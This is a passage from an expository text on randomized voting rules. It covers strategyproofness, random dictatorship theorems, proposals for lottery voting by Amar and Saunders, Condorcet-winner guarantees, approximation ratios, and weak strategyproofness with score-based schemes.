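In both cases y is worth less than 1. The scheme elects x with probability α and z with probability 1 − α, so voter k's expected utility is α and every other voter's is 1 − α. Every voter would be better off if y were elected for certain, which contradicts ex ante Pareto optimality. A fixed dictatorship avoids this contradiction because any lottery that doesn't elect the dictator's favourite for certain makes her worse off.

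Gibbard extends this corollary to ballots that allow ties, and he notes that parts of the proof follow arguments by Zeckhauser. In 1973 Zeckhauser proved a related impossibility result that also covers ballots other than rankings. He showed that a system in which voters follow their own interest can't guarantee outcomes that are both ex ante Pareto optimal and "nondictatorial". By his definition, an outcome with two voters is dictatorial if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last.

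### Scores, coalitions and sets of winners

The random ballot fails to elect the compromise, c, in the example partly because a ranking can't show whether c is worth 0.8 or 0.2 to a voter. An obvious remedy is to let voters give scores, from 1 for their favourite to 0 for their least favourite. A rule could then elect c for certain if every voter's scores favour c over the random ballot's lottery, and use the lottery otherwise.

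This rule is manipulable. Suppose one a-supporter values c at 0.8 and the other at only 0.45, while the b-supporters both value it at 0.8. If everyone is honest, the second a-supporter blocks c because the random ballot is worth 0.49 to her, and the first a-supporter gets 0.56. But the first a-supporter can pretend that b is her favourite by reporting scores of 1 for b, 0.9 for c and 0 for a. This makes b more likely to win if c is blocked, because the fallback lottery becomes a 1/5, b 3/5, c 1/5. That lottery is worth only 0.29 to the second a-supporter, so she no longer blocks c. The b-supporters don't block it either, because the new lottery is worth 0.76 to them and c is worth 0.8. The rule therefore elects c, and the first a-supporter gets 0.8 instead of 0.56.

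More elaborate uses of the scores fail too. Gibbard's 1978 paper on richer ballots allowed each voter finitely many strategies, whereas a continuous scale of scores offers infinitely many. Aanund Hylland covered the infinite case in 1980, proving that with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof rule based on scores must be a random dictatorship if it elects an alternative whenever every voter scores it highest. Under such a rule, voters' scores for their second choices have no effect on the result, however strongly they favour a compromise. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen gave a new proof in 2007, using utilities on a grid of fixed spacing.

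Voters might instead reach the compromise by agreement. If all five rank c first, the random ballot elects c for certain, and all five gain. Groups can therefore manipulate the random ballot, although no single voter can. Salvador Barberà studied group manipulation of lottery schemes in 1979. The proof of Gibbard's second corollary shows that, among ex post efficient schemes with three or more alternatives, only a single fixed dictator is immune to it. Whenever two or more voters have positive weights, there are utilities for which everyone prefers the certain election of y to the lottery, and the voters can bring this about by all ranking y first.

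Such an agreement is hard to keep. If the others rank c first as promised, an a-supporter who breaks her promise replaces the certainty of c with a lottery that has a 1/5 chance of a and a 4/5 chance of c, which is worth 0.84 to her instead of 0.8. The other a-supporter and both b-supporters have the same incentive, and if all four break their promises, each is back at 0.56. Strategyproofness causes this prisoner's dilemma because it makes the honest ballot each voter's best reply to whatever the others do.

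A rule could also return a set of alternatives, such as a shortlist, and leave the final choice for later. Karmokar and colleagues studied lotteries over such sets. In their model, each voter has a utility for every alternative and a belief about the alternatives' relative chances of being the final choice. She values a set at its expected utility under that belief. If voters may hold any such beliefs, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are again random dictatorships, which select only single-member sets.

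More rules are strategyproof if every voter expects an even draw from the selected set. One of them is the bi-dictatorship, which selects the favourites of two fixed voters. It becomes manipulable if voters can expect an uneven draw. Suppose one of the two voters values a at 1, c at 0.8 and b at 0, and the other ranks b first. The first voter thinks that c is twice as likely as b to be chosen in the final stage, and that a is only a third as likely as b. The set {a, b} is then worth 0.25 to her and {b, c} about 0.53, so she does better by naming c as her favourite. With an even draw, the two sets are worth 0.5 and 0.4, so she does better by naming a.

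With four or more alternatives, or with at most three voters, the rules that still qualify under even draws are exactly the mixtures of bi-dictatorships. They add little, because a bi-dictatorship followed by an even draw gives each alternative the same probability as a random dictatorship split equally between two voters. For exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, however, Karmokar and colleagues found strategyproof rules that no mixture of deterministic ones can reproduce. The probabilities in these rules depend on which coalition ranks each alternative first.

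### The case for lottery voting

The random ballot is the only strategyproof and ex post efficient rule that treats all voters equally. This does not settle whether anyone should use it for public decisions. Zeckhauser discussed it in 1973 as the "random dictator system". Amar's *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984) was the first extended treatment of the idea as a way to elect a legislature. Each district would vote much as it does now, then draw one ballot at random and seat the candidate named on it. Amar, a legal scholar, presented this as a thought experiment that exposes faults in existing elections.

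Lottery voting gives each ballot the same chance of deciding the election, however others vote, whereas a local minority's votes have no effect on who wins under majority rule. A supporter of a small party can therefore vote for it without helping the major party she likes least. Amar expected small parties to flourish as a result, since they would no longer need a majority for their votes to count.

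He also expected lottery voting to end gerrymandering, the practice of drawing district boundaries to favour one party. Under majority rule, a party with 26% of the voters can win control of a legislature if its supporters form a bare majority in a bare majority of districts. Under lottery voting, a party's chance in each district equals its share of the vote there, so its expected number of seats is

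s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D = D × (its average share across the D districts).

If the districts have equal numbers of voters, the average equals the party's share of the whole vote, and moving boundaries can't change it. Boundaries still affect how much the result varies. A party with 5% of the vote in each of 100 districts has about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats, and just under a 0.6% chance of winning none. If its supporters instead fill five whole districts, it always wins exactly five seats.

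In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) extended the proposal from elections to direct group decisions. He used it mainly to show that majority rule needs its own defence. He defines democracy as requiring decisions to respond to what members want, and political equality as requiring each member to have an equal chance of influence. Lottery voting meets both conditions, but majority rule can fail the second. If five members of a group of nine always vote together, the votes of the other four never make a difference.

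In one of his examples, a society is made up of "economizers", who are three-quarters of the population and care only about material wealth, and "aesthetes", who would pay to protect beauty and the environment. They face four decisions on issues such as pollution and tree planting. Majority rule gives all four to the economizers. Tossing a coin each time gives the aesthetes two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives them one on average, in proportion to their numbers.

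Proportional influence satisfies fewer voters overall than majority rule. Saunders considers a group of eight that splits five to three in the same way on eight decisions. If the majority always wins, five people get their way eight times, a total of 40. If each side wins in proportion to its size, five people get their way five times and three people get their way three times, a total of 34. Saunders thinks the second distribution is preferable because nobody is shut out. He doesn't extend this judgement to groups whose majorities shift from issue to issue, where each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not and majority rule may well be the better procedure.

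### Extreme options

The most obvious worry about lottery voting is that fanatics could win. Saunders replies that a racist party's policies are wrong because they are unjust, and would be just as wrong if a majority voted for them. Courts can strike down such policies under lottery voting or majority rule. He also argues that people vote differently when their votes can take effect. He cites a Palestinian who voted for Hamas in 2006 only to shock the rival Fatah party, and who said he wouldn't have done so if he had expected Hamas to win. Saunders admits that the overall effect on voting is hard to predict.

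Amar and Saunders also both suggest a minimum level of support. Amar would keep ballots out of the drum unless their candidate had more than about 1% of the vote, because he worried that people might vote for themselves to win the privileges of office. Strategyproofness does not prevent this, because a voter whose first choice is herself is voting honestly when she writes down her own name. Saunders suggests a threshold of 10% for policies, to exclude options that only "a few crackpots" favour.

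A threshold makes the rule manipulable. Suppose 50 voters rank a first, 41 rank b first and 9 rank d first. With a threshold of 10%, d is excluded, and b wins with probability 41/91, or 45.1%. If one d-supporter who prefers b to a votes for b instead, b's probability rises to 42/92, or 45.7%. She gains whatever her exact utilities are, so this is a manipulation even under the weak definition. Voters whose favourite is near or below the threshold again face the wasted-vote problem. Legal limits don't have this defect if they remove unjust options before the vote, on grounds that don't depend on the ballots, because a random ballot among the remaining options is still strategyproof.

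### Bad luck and one-off decisions

Proportional chances can produce disproportionate results. In Saunders's example, the aesthetes lose all four decisions with probability (3/4)⁴, about 32%. Over 20 decisions, the probability that they lose every time falls to about 0.3%. Saunders accepts this risk because he thinks the fairness lies in the procedure, and a minority that has lost every vote so far still has a real chance in the next one. A fixed rotation would guarantee each side its turns, but he thinks it unworkable where the sides aren't permanent, and he expects each side to manipulate the agenda so that important decisions fall on its turn.

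The law of averages is a better defence of a random ballot for a legislature than for a single office. Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, returned to the proposal with the same argument, that odd results in single districts even out across the system. They even out only roughly, since a party with 55% of the vote in every district of a 100-seat legislature fails to win a majority about 18% of the time. For a governor there is nothing to average over, and Amar rejected lottery voting for executive offices. If 2% of voters support eccentrics, a legislature of fifty will have about one eccentric member, who can do little harm, but if fifty states chose their governors this way, each round of elections would put an eccentric in charge of about one state.

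Legislatures can also achieve proportionality with much less luck. Under cumulative voting, each district elects several members, and each voter gets one vote per seat and may give them all to one candidate. Amar preferred lottery voting because it keeps small local districts and doesn't require parties to guess how many candidates to run. He conceded that cumulative voting lets small parties keep experienced legislators and that it had already worked in practice. The case for chance is stronger when a group must choose a single option that can't be divided proportionally.

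Amar nevertheless rejected lottery voting for individual bills, because the losers could resubmit a bill the next day and hope for a better draw. Saunders proposes protecting each decision for a period that the members would set in a separate vote held at the same time. He expects them to choose a reasonable period because they don't yet know whether the protection will help or hurt them. This works less well for lopsided groups, because a side with 90% support is fairly sure to win the draw and so has a strong reason to ask for a long period.

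Successive draws can also favour different sides and leave a group with policies that don't fit together. Saunders points out that majorities can be inconsistent too, for example by voting for lower taxes, more spending on schools and more spending on defence when the budget allows only two of the three. He recommends a single vote on measures that make sense only together. When measures are more loosely connected, he would announce the result of the first vote before holding the second.

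### Compromise

Under majority rule, a group usually has to moderate its demands to win. Lottery voting gives a group with 30% support a 30% chance of getting everything it wants, so the group has less reason to compromise. Saunders replies that some compromises are worse than a gamble. If a project needs a large budget to work, both its supporters and its opponents may prefer an even chance of full funding or none to a small budget that is certain to be wasted.

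This is right for some utilities but not others. In the five-voter example, the a-supporters and b-supporters prefer the gamble if c is worth less than 1/2 to them, and prefer c if it is worth more. The random ballot produces the same lottery in both cases. Saunders's defence therefore applies to conflicts in which the middle option satisfies almost nobody, but not to those in which everyone would be content with it.

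Candidates can still have reason to compromise before the vote, when they choose their positions. Under lottery voting, each additional supporter raises a candidate's chance of winning, even if the candidate already has a majority. Amar describes an incumbent with 60% support who considers courting a further 30% of the electorate. The attempt has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of alienating half of the incumbent's existing supporters. It would lower the chance of re-election from 100% to 90% under majority rule, but raise it from 60% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% under lottery voting.

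Saunders makes the same point about debate. If discussion moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40, the minority has won most of the arguments but still loses under majority rule. Under lottery voting, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 40%. Proportional chances reward persuasion at every level of support, but a moderate option gains only if some voters come to like it best.

Saunders also suggests public voting, which would let groups trade support and check whether the others kept their word. This could solve the prisoner's dilemma in the five-voter example, since the a-supporters and b-supporters could each see whether the other side had voted for c. But employers, neighbours and vote buyers could also see how people voted. The pact would also require voters to rank c above their true favourites, so a group that relies on such pacts gives up the honest ballots that strategyproofness was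 supposed to secure.

### A draw that people can verify

A random ballot leaves much less evidence for checking the result than a majority election, where anyone can recount the votes. Whoever controls the draw can decide the election, and if a candidate with 1% of the vote wins, a recount can't show whether she was lucky or someone rigged the draw.

Election officials have faced a smaller version of this problem. Under the single transferable vote, votes beyond what a candidate needs to win go to the voters' next choices, and some officials randomly pick which ballots to transfer. Amar notes that Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so and that a court upheld the practice in 1941. Australia also drew surplus ballots at random for decades, but later switched to a fractional count because a recount could not reproduce the result.

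The random ballot can't adopt a fractional count because one candidate has to take the seat. But officials could separate the record of the votes from the draw by numbering the ballots, publishing the list without the voters' names, and only then rolling dice in public to pick a number. This would allow a recount to check the list and anyone present to check the dice.

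## Strategyproof rules that favour majority winners

In the five-voter example, the randomized Copeland rule gives the Condorcet winner c a 2/3 chance of winning, compared with 1/5 under the random ballot, but it sometimes elects a Pareto-dominated alternative. By the random dictatorship theorem, every strategyproof scheme other than a random dictatorship can do this.

### Barberà's two families

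Gibbard's theorem covers many schemes that favour particular voters or alternatives. Barberà (1979) showed in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* that a scheme is anonymous (favouring no voter), neutral (favouring no alternative) and strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of a point-voting scheme and a supporting-size scheme.

Under a point-voting scheme, each ballot gives a(1) to its first choice, a(2) to its second choice, and so on. With n voters and m alternatives, these numbers must satisfy

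a(1) ≥ a(2) ≥ … ≥ a(m) ≥ 0 and a(1) + a(2) + … + a(m) = 1/n.

An alternative's probability is the sum of what it receives from all n ballots:

d(x) = Σ a(x's place on voter i's ballot), summed over all voters i.

A supporting-size scheme uses pairwise votes instead. If k voters rank x above y, then x receives b(k) from that comparison and y receives b(n − k). The numbers must satisfy

b(n) ≥ b(n − 1) ≥ … ≥ b(0) ≥ 0 and b(k) + b(n − k) = 2/(m(m − 1)) for every k.

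There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives, so the second condition gives every pair the same total probability to divide. An alternative's probability is the sum of what it receives from its m − 1 comparisons:

d(x) = Σ b(number of voters who rank x above y), summed over all other alternatives y.

The two families correspond to Gibbard's unilateral and duple components. If a mixture of these components is anonymous and neutral, averaging it over all ways of renaming the voters and the alternatives leaves its lotteries unchanged. After averaging, the unilateral components can depend only on an alternative's place on each ballot, so they form a point-voting scheme, while the duple components can depend only on how many voters prefer x to y, so they form a supporting-size scheme. The inequalities ensure that raising an alternative on a ballot never lowers its probability of being chosen.

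For five voters and three alternatives, the random ballot is the point-voting scheme with a(1) = 1/5 and a(2) = a(3) = 0. The randomized Copeland rule is the supporting-size scheme with b(5) = b(4) = b(3) = 1/3 and b(2) = b(1) = b(0) = 0.

### The randomized Borda rule

The randomized Borda rule gives each alternative a probability proportional to its Borda score. It belongs to both families. In the five-voter example, its point-voting numbers are 2/15, 1/15 and 0, and its supporting-size numbers are b(k) = k/15.

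| Alternative | From places on ballots | From pairwise votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 × 2/15 + 1 × 1/15 | 3/15 + 2/15 | 1/3 |
| b | 2 × 2/15 | 2/15 + 2/15 | 4/15 |
| c | 1 × 2/15 + 4 × 1/15 | 3/15 + 3/15 | 2/5 |

Drawing a random pair of alternatives and letting a random voter choose between them gives the same lottery as picking an alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score. This is because an alternative's Borda points on a ballot equal the number of alternatives ranked below it, which is also the number of pairwise comparisons it wins on that ballot.

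An a-supporter could manipulate the ordinary Borda count here by reporting the ranking a, b, c. Under the randomized version, the same lie moves a probability of 1/15 from c to b and leaves a at 1/3, so it only hurts her.

Brandt and colleagues note that several later authors rediscovered the randomized Borda and Copeland rules, apparently without knowing Barberà's work.

### Why the Condorcet winner can't always win

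No strategyproof scheme elects the Condorcet winner for certain whenever there is one. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with three voters and two profiles. The first profile has one voter from each group in the five-voter example:

- voter 1 ranks a, c, b
- voter 2 ranks b, c, a
- voter 3 ranks c, a, b

Alternative c beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so the scheme must elect c with certainty. If voter 1 swaps c and b on her ballot, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. This profile has no Condorcet winner, but the scheme must still give at least one alternative a positive probability.

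Suppose the swap gives a, voter 1's favourite, a positive probability of winning. If she votes honestly, a has no chance. So if she values a much more than c, and c only slightly more than b, she gains by lying.

If b or c has the positive probability instead, the same argument applies to voter 2 or voter 3, because the cycle treats the three voters symmetrically. For example, suppose b has positive probability in the cycle and voter 2's true ranking is b, a, c. If she reports it honestly, a is the Condorcet winner and wins for certain, but she can give b a chance of winning by reporting b, c, a.

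The proof depends on a voter's ability to create a cycle. If the number of voters is odd and only profiles with a Condorcet winner can occur, electing that winner is strategyproof. When c wins, a voter who prefers x already ranks x above c, so no lie can give x more votes against c, and x can't become the Condorcet winner.

In their paper on super Condorcet domains, Brandt and colleagues show that the strategyproof schemes for this setting that make every alternative certain to win at some profile are exactly the mixtures of a random dictatorship and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. A designer who knows that cycles won't occur can therefore favour the Condorcet winner as strongly as she likes.

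### A guarantee of at most 2/m

When any profile can occur, a scheme can still guarantee the Condorcet winner some minimum probability α. Brandt and colleagues proved that with at least three voters and at least three alternatives, α can't exceed 2/m under any strategyproof scheme, even one that favours some voters or alternatives. The randomized Copeland rule attains this bound and is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof scheme that does.

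The proof first averages the scheme over all renamings of voters and candidates, which keeps it strategyproof and can't lower its guarantee. The averaged scheme is anonymous and neutral, so it is a mixture of schemes from Barberà's two families.

In a supporting-size scheme with m alternatives, an alternative can receive a probability of at most 2/(m(m − 1)) from each of its m − 1 comparisons, so its total can't exceed 2/m. A scheme guarantees a Condorcet winner this maximum only if it awards the full amount for every majority, however narrow, which makes it the randomized Copeland rule.

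Point-voting schemes do worse because an alternative's probability depends only on its places on the ballots, not on whether it is a Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example, c is first on one ballot and second on four. Suppose the two b-supporters change their ballots to a, c, b. Then a is first on four ballots and is the Condorcet winner, but c keeps the same places and therefore the same probability. Both a and c must now have a probability of at least α, so α can't exceed 1/2, which is less than 2/3. Brandt and colleagues construct similar profiles for any larger number of alternatives.

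With five voters and three alternatives, the randomized Borda rule guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of at least 2/5. In the example, c gets exactly 2/5 because it wins both its comparisons by the narrowest possible margin. With 101 voters, the guarantee falls to about 0.337, barely more than the 1/3 from a uniform draw. With enough voters, point-voting schemes whose points don't fall in equal steps sometimes give the Condorcet winner less than 1/m.

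The bound of 2/m is low, at 1/2 with four alternatives and 1/5 with ten. It is always twice the probability under a uniform draw. The randomized Copeland rule can elect an alternative only if it is in the random pair, so it gives the Condorcet winner a probability of no more than 2/m, even if every voter ranks that alternative first.

The randomized Copeland rule is better at excluding bad alternatives. It always gives probability zero to a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other in pairwise votes, like b in the five-voter example. No other anonymous, neutral and strategyproof scheme does this.

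If neutrality isn't required, other schemes can match the guarantee of 2/m. One such scheme arranges the alternatives in a circle, draws one at random, and holds a majority vote between it and the next. Each alternative is in two of the m possible contests, so a Condorcet winner again wins with probability 2/m. With only two voters, the bound doesn't apply, because a Condorcet winner must be first on both ballots and any random dictatorship elects it for certain.

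### Nearly efficient rules are nearly random dictatorships

The random dictatorship theorem applies only if Pareto-dominated alternatives have no chance of being chosen. Brandt and colleagues showed that giving them a small chance doesn't allow for much better rules.

They measure how close a strategyproof scheme is to a random dictatorship by the largest γ for which

scheme = γ × (a random dictatorship) + (1 − γ) × (another strategyproof scheme).

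This share depends on how much each voter can raise her second choice's probability by moving it to first place. It is the sum, over all voters, of each voter's smallest such increase across all profiles. Under the randomized Copeland rule the share is zero, because each voter's swap leaves the majority unchanged in some profiles. Under the randomized Borda rule with five voters and three alternatives, every such swap raises the second choice's probability by 1/15, so the share is 5/15, or 1/3. The other 2/3 of the rule draws a voter and elects either of her top two choices with equal probability.

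The theorem holds for three or more alternatives and any ε between 0 and 1:

*If a strategyproof scheme never gives a Pareto-dominated alternative more than (1 − ε)/m, its random dictatorship share is at least ε.*

With four alternatives and a cap of 5%, ε is 0.8, so the scheme must be at least 80% random dictatorship. With a cap of 1%, it must be at least 96%. With a cap of zero, it must be 100%, which is the original theorem.

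The main step is to show that a strategyproof scheme with no random dictatorship share is no more efficient than a uniform draw, meaning that at some profile it gives a dominated alternative probability at least 1/m. For anonymous and neutral schemes, Barberà's formulas make this easy to check at a profile where every voter ranks x first and y second, so that x dominates y.

- In the point-voting part, a share of zero requires a(1) = a(2). So y has the same probability as x, and no alternative has more, which means that y has at least 1/m.
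- In the supporting-size part, y loses unanimously to x and wins unanimously against the other m − 2 alternatives. Its probability is b(0) + (m − 2) · b(n). Since b(0) + b(n) = 2/(m(m − 1)) and b(n) is at least half of that, y again has at least 1/m.

Schemes that favour some voters or alternatives need a longer proof, because averaging them can create a random dictatorship share that wasn't there before.

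If a scheme has a share of γ, the rest of it has no such share, so the whole scheme gives some dominated alternative a probability of at least (1 − γ)/m at some profile. This probability can stay within the cap of (1 − ε)/m only if γ is at least ε.

With four or more alternatives, the only anonymous schemes whose share is exactly ε are mixtures of the random ballot and a uniform draw. So with four alternatives and a cap of 5%, the scheme farthest from the random ballot ignores all ballots and draws uniformly 20% of the time.

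The cap applies to each dominated alternative separately, so it becomes easier to meet as the number of alternatives grows. With 20 alternatives, a uniform draw meets a cap of 5%. A cap on the total probability of all dominated alternatives avoids this problem. With at least four alternatives, an anonymous and neutral strategyproof scheme with no random dictatorship share gives dominated alternatives a total probability of at least 1/2 at some profile. If their total may not exceed 5%, the random dictatorship share must be at least 90%, however many alternatives there are.

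### The price of helping the Condorcet winner

Brandt and colleagues also found the exact trade-off between the two goals. With at least four alternatives and five voters, a strategyproof scheme that guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of α must, at some profile, give a dominated alternative at least

α × (m − 2)/(m − 1).

With four alternatives, a strategyproof scheme that guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of 1/2 must sometimes give a dominated alternative at least 1/3, and one that never gives a dominated alternative more than 5% can guarantee the Condorcet winner at most 7.5%.

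The trade-off arises because a Condorcet winner may be nobody's first choice. To favour such a winner, a point-voting scheme must give points for second places, but it then also gives them to an alternative that every voter ranks second, below the same favourite. A supporting-size scheme must reward narrow pairwise victories, and it must reward unanimous ones at least as much. The Condorcet winner has m − 1 pairwise victories and the unanimous second choice has m − 2, which explains the fraction.

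Among anonymous and neutral schemes, only mixtures of the random ballot and the randomized Copeland rule achieve the best possible trade-off. Gibbard's third example, a coin flip between the two rules, is one such mixture. The following table compares the rules for four alternatives and five voters.

| Scheme | Minimum for a Condorcet winner | Maximum for a dominated alternative | Random dictatorship share |
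|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Randomized Copeland | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Randomized Borda | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Uniform draw | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The coin flip guarantees the Condorcet winner the same probability as a uniform draw does and gives dominated alternatives less. The randomized Borda rule has the same maximum probability for dominated alternatives as the randomized Copeland rule but a lower minimum probability for the Condorcet winner.

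These figures describe the worst profile for each rule, which may be unlike the ones a group faces. If there are four alternatives and 60% of the voters rank the Condorcet winner first, the random ballot elects it with probability 60% and the randomized Copeland rule with probability 50%. The randomized Copeland rule is most useful when the Condorcet winner is a compromise with few first-choice votes.

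The trade-off theorem doesn't cover three alternatives, because a Condorcet winner must then be first on at least one ballot. If nobody ranked c first, at least half the voters would rank the same rival, a or b, first, and c could not beat that rival. The random ballot therefore always gives the Condorcet winner some chance. In the five-voter example, c has one first-choice vote, the fewest possible, so its chance is 1/5.

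### Approximating familiar voting rules

Strategyproof lotteries can also be judged by how well they imitate deterministic rules that elect the alternative with the highest score, rather than by whether they elect a Condorcet winner. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, measured this by the approximation ratio, which is the expected score of the lottery's winner divided by the highest score, at the profile where this fraction is smallest.

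At the profile of the five-voter example, the Borda scores of a, b and c are 5, 4 and 6. The randomized Borda rule elects a winner with an expected score of

(1/3) × 5 + (4/15) × 4 + (2/5) × 6 = 77/15 ≈ 5.13,

which is about 86% of the highest score. A uniform draw achieves 5/6, or about 83%. The small difference is typical. An average alternative always has half of the maximum possible Borda score, so a uniform draw guarantees a ratio of 1/2 without using the ballots. Procaccia proved that the best ratio for any strategyproof scheme approaches 1/2 as the number of alternatives grows. The same is true for the Copeland score, the number of pairwise victories.

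Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first-choice votes, is harder to approximate. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and 1,100 voters, of whom 110 rank alternative a first and 10 rank each of the other alternatives first. The random ballot elects a with probability 1/10, so the winner's expected score is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20 votes, or 18% of a's 110. Procaccia's analysis shows that this split of the votes is the worst case. For m alternatives, the worst-case ratio is 2/(√m + 1).

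No strategyproof scheme can do much better when there are many alternatives. Procaccia's proof uses Gibbard's decomposition to construct an election in which the scheme is unlikely to elect the most popular alternative. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 alternatives. Each pair-based component can elect only two alternatives, so some group of ten alternatives is rarely in the chosen pair. Some group of ten voters also has at most a tenth of the total weight of the single-voter components. Let the other 90 voters each rank first a different alternative outside the group of ten. One of the ten alternatives then has little chance of winning from those voters' components, and we let the ten low-weight voters all rank it first. It has ten first-choice votes while no other alternative has more than one, but the scheme elects it with probability at most 20%. The winner's expected score is therefore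 at most 3 votes, or 30% of the highest score. With m alternatives, this construction limits the ratio to at most 3/√m.

The worst results are for maximin, which scores an alternative by the number of votes it gets in its worst pairwise contest. The best possible ratio is at most 6/m for large m. A single contest can determine an alternative's score. A scheme that draws pairs at random will usually miss that contest, and one voter's ballot doesn't show which contest it is.

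The ratio is an imperfect measure because it depends on how a rule assigns its points. The veto rule, for example, gives an alternative one point for every voter who doesn't rank it last. Most alternatives then score close to the maximum, so a strategyproof scheme can achieve a ratio close to 1. Procaccia points out that minimizing the number of vetoes would be a more natural and harder test. The ratio also doesn't reflect differences that matter in practice. For the Copeland score with many alternatives, the randomized Copeland rule does only slightly better than a uniform draw, but it never elects a Condorcet loser. Procaccia found it difficult to argue that his results gave a positive answer to the question in his title.

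Randomized rules can approximate deterministic ones much more closely if small gains from lying are acceptable. Birrell and Pass (2011) showed in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that these approximately strategyproof rules can approximate any deterministic voting rule.

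## Weaker definitions of strategyproofness

The impossibility results so far rest on a strict definition of strategyproofness. Gibbard counts a lie as a successful manipulation if it raises the voter's expected utility on even one utility scale that fits the voter's ranking. A lie can therefore succeed even when neither the lottery it produces nor the honest lottery stochastically dominates the other. His proof that strategyproof schemes are localized depends on such lies.

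In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) worked out what becomes possible under a weaker definition than Gibbard's. They call Gibbard's definition strong strategyproofness. Weak strategyproofness rules out a lie only if its lottery strictly dominates the honest one, which means the lie benefits the voter on every utility scale that fits the voter's ranking. With two alternatives the definitions coincide, because dominance then ranks every pair of lotteries. Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler first considered the weak version in 1986, and Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin popularized it in 2001 in their work on assigning objects by lottery.

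### The Condorcet rule

The Condorcet rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks an alternative uniformly at random. According to Lederer, Richard Potthoff suggested it in 1970 as a simple strategyproof rule for three alternatives. Whether it is strategyproof depends on the definition of strategyproofness.

In the five-voter example, c wins for certain. Suppose one of the voters who rank a, c, b reports a, b, c instead. Now b beats c by 3 to 2, while a still beats b and c still beats a. This creates a majority cycle, so the rule picks one of the three uniformly at random. If a is worth 1 to her, c is worth t and b is worth 0, her expected utility is t if she is honest and (1 + t)/3 if she lies. She therefore gains from lying if t < 1/2 and loses if t > 1/2.

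A voter can also gain by breaking a cycle. Suppose the ballots with the cycle are sincere. One of the voters who rank b, c, a can report c, b, a, which restores c's majority over b and makes c the Condorcet winner. The outcome changes from the uniform lottery to her second choice, so she gains if c is worth more than half as much to her as b.

Both lies make the rule manipulable in Gibbard's sense, but neither produces a lottery that dominates the honest one. No other lie does so either, with any number of alternatives, because a lie can change the outcome in only three ways:

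- It can replace a Condorcet winner x with another, y. The voter must then reverse x's majority over y, which she can do only if she truly ranks x above y, so she is worse off.
- It can replace a Condorcet winner with the uniform draw. She must then move some alternative above the winner that she truly ranks below it. The winner is therefore not her last choice, and the draw gives her last choice a chance it didn't have before.
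- It can replace the uniform draw with a Condorcet winner y. She must then move y up, so y isn't her favourite, and her favourite loses its chance of winning.

The Condorcet rule is therefore weakly strategyproof. Strongly strategyproof schemes can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m.

### Schemes built from scores

The Condorcet rule belongs to a large class that Brandt and Lederer call score-based schemes. Such a scheme gives each alternative a score s(x) ≥ 0 at every profile and makes the probabilities proportional to the scores:

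d(x) = s(x) / (sum of all alternatives' scores).

The scores must satisfy three conditions whenever a voter swaps two neighbours on her ballot:

- *Localized:* every other alternative keeps its score.
- *Monotonic:* the score of the alternative that moves up doesn't fall.
- *Balanced:* the scores of the two swapped alternatives either both change or both stay the same.

At most one alternative may have an infinite score, and that alternative is certain to win. The balance condition has exceptions for infinite scores. The Condorcet rule gives the Condorcet winner an infinite score and every other alternative a score of 1.

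Gibbard's conditions apply to the probabilities, so one of the swapped alternatives must lose whatever the other gains. Scores don't need a constant total. Squared plurality failed Gibbard's test because a swap can change the sum of the squares, but the squares themselves meet all three conditions.

Brandt and Lederer prove that every score-based scheme is weakly strategyproof. They lead from the honest ballot to the lie by swaps that exchange each pair of alternatives at most once. The voter's favourite then only moves down and her last choice only moves up, so the favourite's score can't rise and the last choice's score can't fall. Each of the three cases can occur under squared plurality:

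| Total score | Lie | Scores of a, b, c | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | c, a, b votes for a | 4, 4, 1 become 9, 4, 0 | Her favourite, c, falls from 1/9 to 0 |
| Falls | a, c, b votes for c | 9, 4, 0 become 4, 4, 1 | Her last choice, b, rises from 4/13 to 4/9 |
| Unchanged | a, c, b votes for c | 4, 4, 1 become 1, 4, 4 | Her favourite, a, falls from 4/9 to 1/9 |

If the total rises, the favourite gets a smaller share, so the new lottery can't dominate. If the total falls, the last choice gets a larger share, which also rules out dominance. If the total stays the same, the first alternative in her true ranking whose score has changed must have a lower score than before, so she is less likely to get that alternative or something better.

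Scores of zero complicate the first two cases. If a voter's favourite has no chance of winning, its share can't fall, so the proof has to use her highest-ranked alternative with a positive score instead. The balance condition makes this possible. Without it, a voter could lower the score of her second choice without raising that of her last choice. Suppose two voters choose among three alternatives by drawing evenly from those that neither ranks last. If their rankings are a, c, b and c, a, b, then a and c each win with probability 1/2. If the first voter reports a, b, c instead, she ranks c last while the other voter still ranks b last, so a wins for certain, which makes the lie a manipulation even in the weak sense.

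The random dictatorship theorem fails under the weak definition. Squared plurality treats all voters alike and is ex post efficient, because it gives probability zero to any alternative without first-choice votes, but it isn't a random dictatorship. Higher powers of the plurality score bring the rule arbitrarily close to ordinary plurality, and higher powers of the Copeland score approximate the deterministic Copeland rule in the same way. In the five-voter example, a, b and c have Copeland scores of 1, 0 and 2, so c wins with probability 2/3 under the randomized Copeland rule, 4/5 with squared scores and 1,024/1,025 with tenth powers.

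With four alternatives, the tenth power gives any Condorcet winner a probability of at least 98%. It also gives each Pareto-dominated alternative less than 2%, because the alternative that dominates it has at least one more victory. Raising the Condorcet winner's score to infinity makes it certain to win and keeps the 2% limit. No strongly strategyproof scheme comes close to this combination.

### Limits for strict rankings

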